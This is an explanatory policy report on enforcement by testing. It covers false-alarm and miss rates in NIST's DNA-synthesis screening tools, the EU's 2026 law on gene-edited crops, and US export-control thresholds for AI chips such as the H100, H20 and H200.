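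Each of the six tools flagged at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly. All six were right on 923 of the 999 fragments. On 72 of the remaining 76, only one tool was wrong. A majority vote would have classified every fragment correctly.

These results are good, but NIST chose fragments whose status was meant to be clear. Real orders include engineered sequences and genes whose role in disease is disputed. The developers had also worked together beforehand to align their definitions. An earlier version of one tool, built before this, was less accurate because it flagged more harmless fragments.

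The false alarms determine how much work suppliers face. At least one tool wrongly flagged 33 of the 500 harmless fragments, and two tools flagged one of them, making 34 false alarms in 3,000 decisions (six tools judging 500 fragments each). The average rate was therefore

*34 / 3,000 ≈ 1.1%.*

The table shows how many orders staff would have to review if a supplier received 10,000 harmless ones, each similar to one of NIST's fragments. It assumes that each review takes half an hour, which is an invented figure.

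| When staff review an order | False-alarm rate in the test | Reviews per 10,000 orders | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool of average accuracy flags it | 1.1% | 113 | 57 |
| Any of the six tools flags it | 6.6% | 660 | 330 |
| At least four of the six tools flag it | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row comes from a test on 500 harmless fragments. A true false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, or 60 reviews per 10,000 orders, could still produce no false alarms in a test of that size. A supplier would also have to pay for six tools.

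An ordinary gene is longer than 200 letters, so the software has more chances to make a mistake. If each order contained five 200-letter fragments and the errors were independent, an average tool would wrongly flag about 550 of the 10,000 orders. The true number would probably be lower, because a tool that wrongly flags one part of a gene is likely to flag the next part for the same reason. Just over half of the wrongly flagged fragments came from a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has relatives that cause disease, so a supplier whose customers mostly order human genes might see fewer false alarms.

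Most flags would be wrong even with an accurate tool, as in the earlier example of boxes at a port. If 10 more orders contained real sequences of concern, the average tool would flag nearly all of them, along with the 113 harmless ones, so about 8% of its flags would be correct. Most of those ten customers would probably be legitimate scientists, so staff would review many flags without finding a threat. Laird and colleagues warn that the resulting fatigue can lead reviewers to miss a dangerous order.

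Shorter windows are likely to add to the work of reviewing matches, because related organisms have more short stretches of DNA in common than long ones. Exact matches of 50 nucleotides are very unlikely to occur by chance, since there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences. In 2006, fear of false alarms was already a reason for suppliers not to screen short sequences. NIST's test does not give an error rate for the new 50-nucleotide rule, because its fragments were all 200 nucleotides long.

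The misses averaged about 1.5% per tool. Many came from disagreements about definitions rather than from a failure to find the match. For example, developers disagreed about whether a gene that helps a bacterium survive in its host should count as a cause of disease if harmless bacteria have a similar gene. Better software cannot settle such disagreements unless someone decides what the rule should cover.

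### Testing suppliers

A supplier with accurate software can still ignore a flag or accept a poor explanation from a customer. The 2024 framework mostly relied on suppliers to report their own compliance. They could post a statement on a public website or give one to the customer and the funding agency, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *key policies*. In Molecular Assemblies' one-paragraph *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, the company declares that it complies and promises to update the statement if anything changes, but gives no test results. The company may well have screened carefully, but a scientist buying DNA could not tell from the statement.

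Self-reporting also puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage. Gammack says screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally requires turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. The suppliers' main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has 34 members and a common protocol, but he calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

An outsider can test the whole process by placing an order that should raise suspicion and recording what the supplier does. A reporter for *The Guardian* did something similar in 2006, when he bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA that scientists had helped him design to be as safe as possible. His article revealed that many suppliers screened only some of their orders or none at all.

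One such purchase can expose a failure but cannot establish that a supplier is reliable. If a supplier catches a share *s* of suspicious orders, its chance of catching *n* independent test orders in a row is *sⁿ*. A supplier that catches 95% has a 60% chance of passing a test with ten orders, and one that catches 80% has an 11% chance. To be 95% confident that a supplier catches at least 95% of suspicious orders, a tester would need to see it catch 59 in a row. Each order takes up the supplier's time, so regulators have reason to test software on large sets of files and use fewer live orders to check how staff respond.

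The 2026 policy provides for both. NIST is to test screening services and suppliers adversarially, and the services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. Direct reporting gives suppliers less reason to ignore a flag to keep a sale, because the authorities will know about it anyway. Hopkins recommends expanding the American independent screening industry, which would also spare small suppliers the cost of building their own systems.

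Publishing detailed results would help honest customers choose a supplier, but it could also help malicious customers do so. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, therefore want disclosures to leave some uncertainty about individual suppliers. Their targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. A regulator could do the same by publishing a list of certified suppliers and keeping their scores confidential.

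### Records of past orders

Order records can help when identification fails. If a dangerous organism appeared and investigators found synthetic DNA in it, they could look for matching orders and trace the buyers. A supplier could also rescreen old orders with improved software and find a sequence that earlier versions had missed, whereas a wildlife officer cannot go back and inspect a box that she released unopened.

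Both uses require records of orders that nobody flagged. The 2023 guidance recommended keeping details of orders that contained sequences of concern for at least three years, and for longer, such as eight years, if this was not too burdensome. A supplier that kept only those records would have no record of an order its software had missed. Records of all orders would take little storage, since each order is a short text file, but customers may object because their sequences can reveal valuable research. The guidance also recommended that suppliers protect customers' identities and intellectual property.

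In June 2026 a group of scientists, technology executives and former officials called for mandatory record-keeping as well as screening. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wanted the records so that orders could be traced, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Tracing begins only after something has gone wrong. The prospect of it may deter some buyers, but it does little to stop someone who uses a stolen identity or does not expect to survive.

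## Gene-edited crops in the European Union

EU law has classed plants as genetically modified partly by the technique that breeders used. Two plants with identical DNA can differ in how they were produced, just as a wild python and a farmed one can. An inspector could therefore read a plant's whole genome and still not know which law applies, whereas a supplier of synthetic DNA can decide whether an order needs review by reading its sequence. In June 2026 the EU relaxed the rule for many gene-edited plants, after its own laboratories had advised that they could not fully enforce it.

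### How laboratories detect genetically modified food

Older genetically modified (GM) crops contain DNA that a developer inserted, often from another species. Developers have reused a small set of parts in many of these crops, such as a piece of virus DNA that switches on the new gene. Laboratories look for these shared parts with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the DNA-copying method used in the shark-fin tests, so they can catch a GM crop they have never seen.

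If the screen is positive, a more specific test identifies the crop, and another measures its share of the ingredient. Food needs a label if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from an authorised GM crop. Smaller traces are exempt if they are accidental or unavoidable. EU law allows no unauthorised GM material in food.

The screening test often cannot detect gene editing. A breeder uses a molecular tool such as CRISPR to cut the plant's DNA at a chosen place, and the cell may delete or change a few DNA letters as it repairs the cut. If the breeder inserted foreign DNA so that the plant's cells would make the tool, later crosses can remove that DNA. The finished plant may differ from its parent by a single letter.

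That letter could also have changed by chance, or because a breeder treated seeds with chemicals or radiation, an older practice that the EU exempts from its GM rules. A rough calculation shows how often chance alone would produce the same change. In thale cress, a small plant much studied by geneticists, each letter mutates with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹ per generation. A letter can change into any of three others, so for a plant with two copies of the gene, the chance of one particular new mutation is

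*2 × (7 × 10⁻⁹) / 3 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹,*

or about one plant in 200 million. If oilseed rape mutates at a similar rate and farmers grow 40 plants per square metre, the mutation will appear by chance in about one plant per 500 hectares. Two particular mutations would almost never appear together by chance, so a combination of edits is much better evidence of editing. But the edits can separate when someone crosses the plant, and a descendant may inherit only one.

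### From the 2018 ruling to the 2026 law

On 25 July 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the newer techniques in case C-528/16, brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and others. The EU's main law on releasing GM organisms, from 2001, exempts some methods of causing mutations (mutagenesis). The court held that the exemption does not cover methods that appeared, or mostly developed, after the law was adopted. Gene-edited plants therefore needed the same authorisation as other GM crops, even if they contained no foreign DNA.

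The Commission then asked its scientists and the national control laboratories what this meant for testing. The European Network of GMO Laboratories' *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by new mutagenesis techniques* (2019) distinguishes edits known to laboratories from unknown ones.

| What the laboratory knows | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The edit, which is unique to one plant line | The plant's identity, though its share of a product may be hard to measure if only a few letters changed |
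| The edit, which could also arise without editing | That the mutation is present, but not what caused it |
| Nothing about the edit | Very little: PCR screening does not work, and sequencing may reveal a difference but not its cause |

The network considered it "highly improbable" that laboratories would detect unauthorised edited products without prior information about the altered sequences. It acknowledged that it had done no experiments of its own and that several of its conclusions were theoretical. A further review by Sowa, Barbante and Broothaerts, *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by targeted mutagenesis*, concluded that analytical testing could not support traceability for all such products.

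Measuring the share of edited material is hard because the test must distinguish two nearly identical sequences. If it wrongly counts 1% of ordinary copies of a gene as edited, a shipment with no edited material will appear to contain 1%, above the labelling limit.

The problem also affected breeders who wanted to follow the law. According to *Regulatory requirements for the identification, detection and quantification of gene-edited products* (2025), an application to sell a GM product must include methods to detect, identify and quantify it. A breeder whose edit matched a natural mutation could not supply a method that identified the plant as edited. An importer who did not declare such an edit would probably escape detection.

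In November 2019 the EU's member governments asked the Commission for a study of the ruling's consequences. In the study, published in 2021, the Commission concluded that the existing law was unsuitable for these plants, and it proposed a new one in 2023. Parliament adopted its position in April 2024, but governments took longer to agree. According to the Council of the European Union, the Polish presidency, which led the governments' talks in the first half of 2025, considered patents the main outstanding issue.

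In December 2025, negotiators reached a provisional deal on a law for gene-edited plants. The Council adopted its position on 21 April 2026, and Parliament approved the law on 17 June by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* reported. The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. The European Commission says the existing GM rules cover these plants until then.

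### The limits for category 1

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at chosen places. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from the breeders' gene pool, meaning the plant's own species and others that breeders can cross with it. Plants with DNA from outside that pool remain under the old GM rules.

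Category 1 plants are exempt from the GM rules, while category 2 plants stay under them with some adjustments. To qualify for category 1, a plant must meet all the conditions below that apply to its technique.

| Condition for category 1 | What a laboratory could check | What it would need from the breeder |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted mutagenesis: each substitution or insertion is at most 20 letters long (deletions can be any length) | The length of each change | The edited sites and the parent plant's sequence |
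| Targeted mutagenesis: at most 3 changes per protein-coding sequence, not counting introns (stretches cut out before the protein is made) or regulatory sequences | The number of differences from the parent | Which differences came from editing |
| Cisgenesis: inserted or substituted DNA exists as a continuous sequence in the gene pool, and no change interrupts a gene unless the result already occurs in the pool | Whether the DNA matches known sequences, and where it sits | The source of the DNA, if no database contains it |
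| Both: at most 20 changes in total per monoploid genome (one basic set of chromosomes) | The number of differences from the parent | Which differences came from editing |
| Both: no foreign DNA left over from the breeding process | Whether known foreign sequences are present | Which foreign DNA the breeder used |
| Both: the intended traits do not include herbicide tolerance or production of a known insecticide | Whether the plant has the trait | What the breeder intended |

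The overall limit grows with the number of chromosome sets. Maize, which has two, could have up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, could have up to 120.

A laboratory could check most of these numbers if it had the edited plant, its parent and the breeder's list of edits. An inspector with only a bag of flour could not, because plant varieties differ at many places in their DNA through ordinary breeding and natural mutation, and she would not know which differences count towards the limits. The last condition depends on the breeder's purpose, which a test can only suggest. For example, spraying a plant can show that it tolerates a herbicide, but not that the breeder intended it to.

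Officials will therefore decide from the breeder's file. The breeder must submit DNA sequence data, a description of the techniques, and evidence that no foreign DNA remains. The breeder must also declare that none of the plant's intended traits is excluded, with scientific evidence linking the edits to those traits. The regulation does not require category 1 breeders to submit a seed sample or a detection method, although the Commission has not yet written the detailed requirements.

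A national authority has 30 working days to examine a request for a field trial and report on it. For requests to sell a plant, the European Food Safety Authority has 30 working days to give its view, and the Commission then has another 30 to prepare a decision. Approved plants go into a public database, and their seed must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number. Food made from the plants needs no such label. Offspring from conventional crosses keep the NGT-1 status without a new check.

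The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* says authorities will check compliance through inspections and documents, with laboratory testing only for category 2. For category 1, an inspector will mainly need to look up the plant's number. Someone could still sell an edited variety without requesting category 1 status, and a laboratory would probably miss the edit. But breeders have less reason to hide an edit when approval takes a few months and exempts the plant from the GM rules.

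### The test for one oilseed rape

In 2020 researchers published a test for a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape developed by the company Cibus. Byrne (2020) reported in *Non-GMO advocates hail 'first open source detection test'* that campaign groups, non-GM food associations and a food retailer backed the work and called it the first public detection method for a gene-edited crop. The researchers said the test resolved doubts about whether regulators could treat edited crops like older GM crops.

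Official laboratories replied that the test detects the mutation but cannot show how it arose. Cibus has said that the mutation arose by chance in cell culture, not from its editing tool. If so, a positive result would identify the company's crop without showing that it was gene-edited.

Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by "detect". If regulators know a line's mutation and no other crop on the market has it, they can use the test to identify that line and enforce the rule. Britain's Food Standards Agency similarly considers that identification and measurement may be possible when enough is known about a change and it is specific to one line. But if another breeder produces the same mutation with chemicals, the test will wrongly flag that lawful crop. The European network had already accepted in principle that a laboratory can test for a known edit. The researchers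 demonstrated such a test but did not show how to find an unknown edit.

This difficulty remains under the new law. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides belongs in category 2 even if only one letter of its DNA changed, so it still needs authorisation, labelling and a detection method. Regulators can relax the method's performance requirements if the applicant can justify a claim that no method could identify and quantify the plant. For food and feed, the EU reference laboratory must assess the claim and publish its assessment.

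### Enforcing the rule through documents

Opponents of the reform argued that a rule can work without a test that proves origin. EU traceability law already requires companies that handle GM products to pass on information about them. If breeders declared every edit and deposited its sequence, seed sellers, farmers and food companies could keep records, and laboratories could test for the declared edits. Shoppers already rely on records for claims that laboratories cannot verify, such as whether an egg came from a free-range hen.

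Campaigners also blamed governments for the lack of tests. GMWatch, a group critical of GM crops, said that new GM organisms can be detected and that the obstacle was a lack of political will. It also stressed that the laboratories had reached their 2019 conclusions without doing experiments. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that follows GM policy, reports that the laboratories discussed the detection problem in April 2016 and that the Commission did not follow up. More research would probably have produced more tests for known edits, but it could not have shown what caused a mutation when the DNA is the same whatever the cause.

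Supporters of the reform replied that paperwork cannot reveal an edit that nobody declared. This matters most for imports, because a country that does not regulate edited plants may not require its growers to record them. Inf'OGM quoted Guy Van den Eede of the Commission's research centre as saying that authorities needed to find unknown products and that the proposed detection systems were "complicated, time-consuming and costly". Documents can support the labelling of declared crops, but without a test, a careless or dishonest supplier is unlikely to be caught.

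Supporters also questioned whether tracing these plants was worthwhile. The regulation treats category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones, with comparable risks. If so, there is little safety reason to pay for separate records through the whole food chain. But traceability also serves consumers who object to the technique itself, even when the resulting DNA is equivalent.

The final law keeps the documents for seed but drops them for most food. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, which they can avoid by reading seed labels. Accidental or technically unavoidable traces of these plants will not break the organic rules. The trade body IFOAM Organics Europe counted the seed labels as a success, but it and the seed-saving group Arche Noah criticised the lack of consumer labelling, according to Food Ingredients First.

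### How much enforceability influenced the reform

One reason the regulation's preamble gives for the change is that the GM rules are difficult to implement and enforce for these plants. It cites the laboratories' finding that tests cannot distinguish products with identical DNA. It also says that the authorisation requirements can be disproportionate to the plants' risks and that the old law did not encourage useful innovation.

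Politicians emphasised the economic case. Jessica Polfjärd, who led the work in Parliament, said that lawmakers had chosen "innovation, competitiveness, and food security", according to WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026). Industry wanted the change too. Opponents complained in an open letter, published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2021), that the GM crop industry had supplied 74% of the input to a Commission consultation. That figure measures the industry's share of the input, but not whether its arguments were sound or how much they changed the result.

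The numerical limits are better evidence of what lawmakers wanted. A paper from the Council of the European Union (2023) indicates that the criteria took account of how many mutations typically occur in a single plant. The drafters were therefore considering what nature and conventional breeding can produce, rather than what a laboratory can detect. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible 20-letter sequences, so an arbitrary insertion of that length would almost never arise independently at the same place. A laboratory that knew the sequence could confidently identify a plant with such an insertion, but the plant can still qualify for category 1. Herbicide-tolerant plants go into category 2 even if their only edit is a single letter, which can make them impossible to distinguish from conventional mutants.

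If lawmakers had mainly wanted an enforceable rule, they would have had good reason to exempt the second plant and regulate the first. They left herbicide-tolerant plants out of the exemption because of concerns about resistant weeds and heavier herbicide use, even though laboratories may struggle to enforce that rule. The detection problem weakened the case for the old law and made it hard for some breeders to comply, but views about risk and the wish for new crops had more influence on which plants the EU exempted.

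## How export rules define a controlled AI chip

An AI chip is easier to inspect than a gene-edited plant, whose history a laboratory cannot recover from its DNA. A laboratory can measure almost everything that matters about a chip, and the maker publishes its speed. Defining a controlled chip in American export rules is still difficult because the government is concerned about what a buyer could do with thousands of chips, and the specifications of one chip are only a rough guide to that.

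The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that BIS wants to limit China's access to fast chips because AI models trained on them can help a country design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

The rules are meant to control the ability to train and run powerful AI models. That ability depends on how many chips the buyer assembles, how it links them and how good its engineers are, so a chip still in its box does not have it. The same chips can also be used to forecast the weather or recommend products to shoppers. BIS therefore uses a proxy threshold based on specifications that the maker fixes before the chip leaves the factory.

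### Calculating speed and density

An AI model's calculations consist mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. BIS counts each such step as two operations. Its measure of a chip's speed, total processing performance (TPP), is

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.*

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips typically do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying that speed by the bit length gives similar results for either length. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

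Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, its leading AI chip when the controls began, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The chip reaches this speed only by skipping some of the zeros in a model's calculations. BIS counts the speed without this shortcut, which is half as high:

*H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.*

The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia built for the Chinese market, does 296 trillion such operations per second:

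*H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368.*

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts that use three-dimensional transistors. Both chips have an area of about 814 mm², so the H100's density is 19.4 and the H20's is 2.9.

BIS added density to stop companies from evading the main limit simply by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a company cut the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could put the four back together on one circuit board. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so the rule would cover it.

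The cut-offs in force since November 2023, as reported by Export Compliance Daily, form two bands.

| Band | A chip is in the band if it has |
|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The 2023 rule let exporters ship lower-band chips to China if they notified BIS in advance and the bureau did not object. The H20 falls just outside both bands.

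### Chips built to fit the limits

The first rule, in October 2022, instead used data transfer speed as its second test. It covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on the measure BIS later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, the figure given in Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. This speed matters because developers train a large model on many chips at once. The chips constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave them idle.

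These limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, which had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400, and then the H800, an H100 with the same change.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
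| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H800 did the arithmetic that AI models use as fast as the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software that let the chips calculate while they exchanged data, which recovered much of the time lost to the slower links.

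In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate test. It said it was widening the rule because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. The A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their TPP alone.

Nvidia responded with three chips for China, each just under a different cut-off. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was below 2,400. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912, but its density of about 3.14 was below 3.2. The smallest, the L2, had a density of more than 5, but its TPP of 1,544 was below 1,600.

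For the H20, Nvidia cut the arithmetic speed by 85%. It also restored the link speed to 900, since the rule no longer limited it, and gave the chip faster memory than the H100. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, matters greatly for running a finished model. To write each word or part of a word, the chip has to read all of the model's weights, the numbers that the model consists of. If those take up 70 gigabytes, the highest possible rates for a single user are

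*H100: 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 per second;*

*H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 per second.*

The supposedly weaker chip is therefore about a fifth faster at this task. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them and arithmetic becomes the limit. The H100 is also far better for training. But the 2023 rule left much of the ability to run models uncontrolled, and that ability became more valuable as developers built models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

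In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its chip controls (BIS 2024). The new limit applied to memory chips sold separately, but not to the same kind of memory inside a finished processor such as the H20.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to the company's securities filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, and the government worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The US government began granting licences that August, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

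### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centres

BIS did not want to require licences for ordinary gaming cards, so chips with a TPP below 4,800 are outside both bands unless the maker designed or marketed them for data centres.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, a gaming card for China, shows how much this clause matters. Nvidia disabled some of the original RTX 4090's circuits to lower its TPP from about 5,285 to about 4,707, but the new card's density is still 7.7. If Nvidia sold the same chip for data centres, that density would put it in the upper band.

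Measuring a chip can't show whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. An official would have to look at brochures, sales records, the shape of the card and the terms of use. Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software forbids most use in data centres, which supports the company's claim that the cards are meant for gaming. But buyers can ignore the licence, and Chinese workshops have rebuilt RTX 4090 gaming cards to fit into servers.

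The clause is even harder for a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, because a customer may lie about what a chip is for. In 2024 analysts found silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, a company that could not lawfully buy it. In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. Factories and packaging companies must now presume that certain advanced chips are upper-band data-centre chips. They could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved or authorised the chip's designer, or in some cases by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The H100 has 80 billion.)

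BIS had replaced a judgement about purpose with a count. In November 2026 it largely stopped letting designers with links to certain countries rely on that count. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the designer must now generally be approved or authorised, so the decision depends mainly on who designed the chip.

### The H200 and testing before export

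In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (Pillsbury, 2026). The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporting the H200 to China still requires a licence, but BIS now judges applications case by case, whereas before it would have refused nearly all of them.

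The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS evidently chose them to fit chips already on sale. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over both, at about 36,000 and 8,000. The policy doesn't limit link speed, but exporters have to report it.

Other conditions make it hard to repeat what Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A company's exports of a product to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip that Nvidia made only for China would therefore have a quota of zero.

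Every shipment must also pass an independent test in the United States before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country, must not be under Chinese control, and may have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It checks four figures against the licence application: TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and the amount of memory packaged with the processor. The laboratory can choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

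The rule does not prescribe a test method, a sample size or an acceptable error rate. The method matters because TPP is a theoretical maximum that chips rarely reach in practice. If a laboratory timed a chip and got a result equivalent to a TPP of 12,000, that would show that the chip's TPP was at least 12,000, but not that it was below 21,000. To show that, the laboratory would also have to establish how many arithmetic units the chip has and the highest clock speed it can run at. For a well-known product such as the H200, this mostly confirms what is already known. Testing is more useful for catching a seller who slows a chip with software that the buyer could remove, or who ships a faster chip under the H200's name.

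The test also brings the chips into the United States. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and BIS still refuses by default to license exports to China from other countries, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that eligible H200s imported on their way to China face a 25% tariff. Testing the chips in an American laboratory therefore lets the government collect the tariff.

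Few chips reached mainland China, for reasons unrelated to their speed. China restricted imports to encourage companies to buy domestic processors. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, and most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

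Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. Financial Express, citing Reuters, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At roughly $25,000 each, those chips would cost about $15 billion, far more than the reported sales, so most of them must have been unsold or counted elsewhere, or the estimate is too high.

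The main criticism of the licences concerned the buyers. One approved company, New Matrix, listed an apparently empty building as its address, and its owners had ties to a private equity firm under American trade restrictions, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Testing the chips does not reveal these problems. Laboratories send their certificates to BIS, and the rule does not require anyone to publish them, so outsiders may never learn how many chips failed.

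### Arguments over numerical limits

Supporters of numerical limits value the certainty they provide. A company can work out before it makes a chip whether it will need a licence, and two officials with the same datasheet should reach the same answer. Someone has to do the calculation only once for each chip model, and after that a customs officer can look up the model number. A rule like that would help inspectors of shark fins or eels, but the customs officer still has to trust that the chip in the box matches its label.

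Companies replied in 2022 that the rules were complicated. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them, and that smaller firms might refuse lawful sales to be safe. Another said that tens of millions of items needed marking, analysis or other handling. BIS disagreed that the rules were so difficult, but it simplified the calculations in 2023. Much of the remaining complexity comes from the provisions on countries, owners and uses, which would be needed whatever the rule measured.

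Critics of thresholds point to the redesigned chips. Nvidia complied with the law each time, but Chinese customers still got much of what BIS had meant to withhold. Defenders can answer that a limit has worked if it makes the seller offer a worse product. That argument is strong for the H20 as a training chip, because matching the TPP of 1,000 H100s takes about 6,700 H20s, which use nearly four times as much electricity at their rated power and need many more links. The argument is weak for the A800, whose only change was a one-third cut in link speed.

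BIS can close such gaps, but it took a year to restrict the A800 and about 18 months to restrict the H20. The 2025 requirement was harder to design around because it also covered chips comparable to the H20, but sellers could not be sure which combinations of memory bandwidth and link speed counted as comparable. To prevent redesign, regulators have to give up some of the predictability of a numerical threshold.

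Fixed limits also become outdated as computers get faster. The United States restricted exports of fast computers long before the AI boom, and in 1999 a desktop machine, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded one of the limits. The government soon raised that limit, and BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) later replaced the performance measure itself. This is happening to the AI limits too, since the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, already exceeds 4,800.

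Officials can raise a limit as technology advances, and Kessler defended the H200 policy on those grounds. Whether they should depends on the purpose of the control. If the aim is to keep American companies ahead, the limit can rise along with their best chips. But a limit meant to prevent a rival from training a model that helps design weapons ought to fall, because old chips remain dangerous after new ones appear and developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing.

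### A limit for whole data centres

The most basic objection is that limiting each chip does little to restrict what many linked chips can do together. A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any. In November 2026 BIS addressed both points by limiting the combined TPP that a customer can use.

Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, suppliers need a licence for controlled chips if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. This is equivalent to

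*12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.*

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), capacity at separate sites counts together if the sites operate as a single pool, so an operator cannot stay under the limit just by splitting chips among them. The limit is low compared with that of an earlier rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes would have allowed unlicensed orders more than twice as large, though the government never enforced it.

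DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total about 32 million TPP, well above the new limit. But TPP measures speed, and total computing also depends on time. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on its cluster. At the same efficiency, 758 of these chips would stay within the limit and could finish the same training in about five months.

The total also appears to leave out slower chips. The rule applies to chips above the 2023 cut-offs, and the H20 is below them, so a data centre could apparently offer thousands of H20s without adding to its total. BIS could still restrict them individually, as it did in 2025.

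The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so BIS again has to consider purpose. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for this, because the bureau previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export and asked Congress for a law on remote access, which has not passed.

Datasheets are enough to calculate the total for a building full of known chips. They do not show which customers use the chips or who owns those customers, so suppliers must now get this information from the data centre. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

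## Finding controlled AI chips in shipments and data centres

Once an officer knows a chip's model, she can look up whether the export rules cover it. She still has to find the chip among ordinary computer parts and work out its final destination. At the time of the cases below, an exporter could generally send Nvidia's H100 or H200 to a data centre in Thailand without a licence but needed one for China. An officer at an American airport cannot tell by looking at a chip whether the buyer will keep it in Bangkok or forward it to Shenzhen.

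### Identifying a chip

Exporters ship AI chips as single cards, on baseboards that hold up to eight chips, or inside complete servers. A card weighs little more than a kilogram, and the average price in one of the cases below was about $23,000. At that price, a card is worth about fifteen times as much per kilogram as the glass eels that French officers found in luggage in Paris. A server with eight chips can weigh over 100 kilograms, but it looks like many other servers from the outside.

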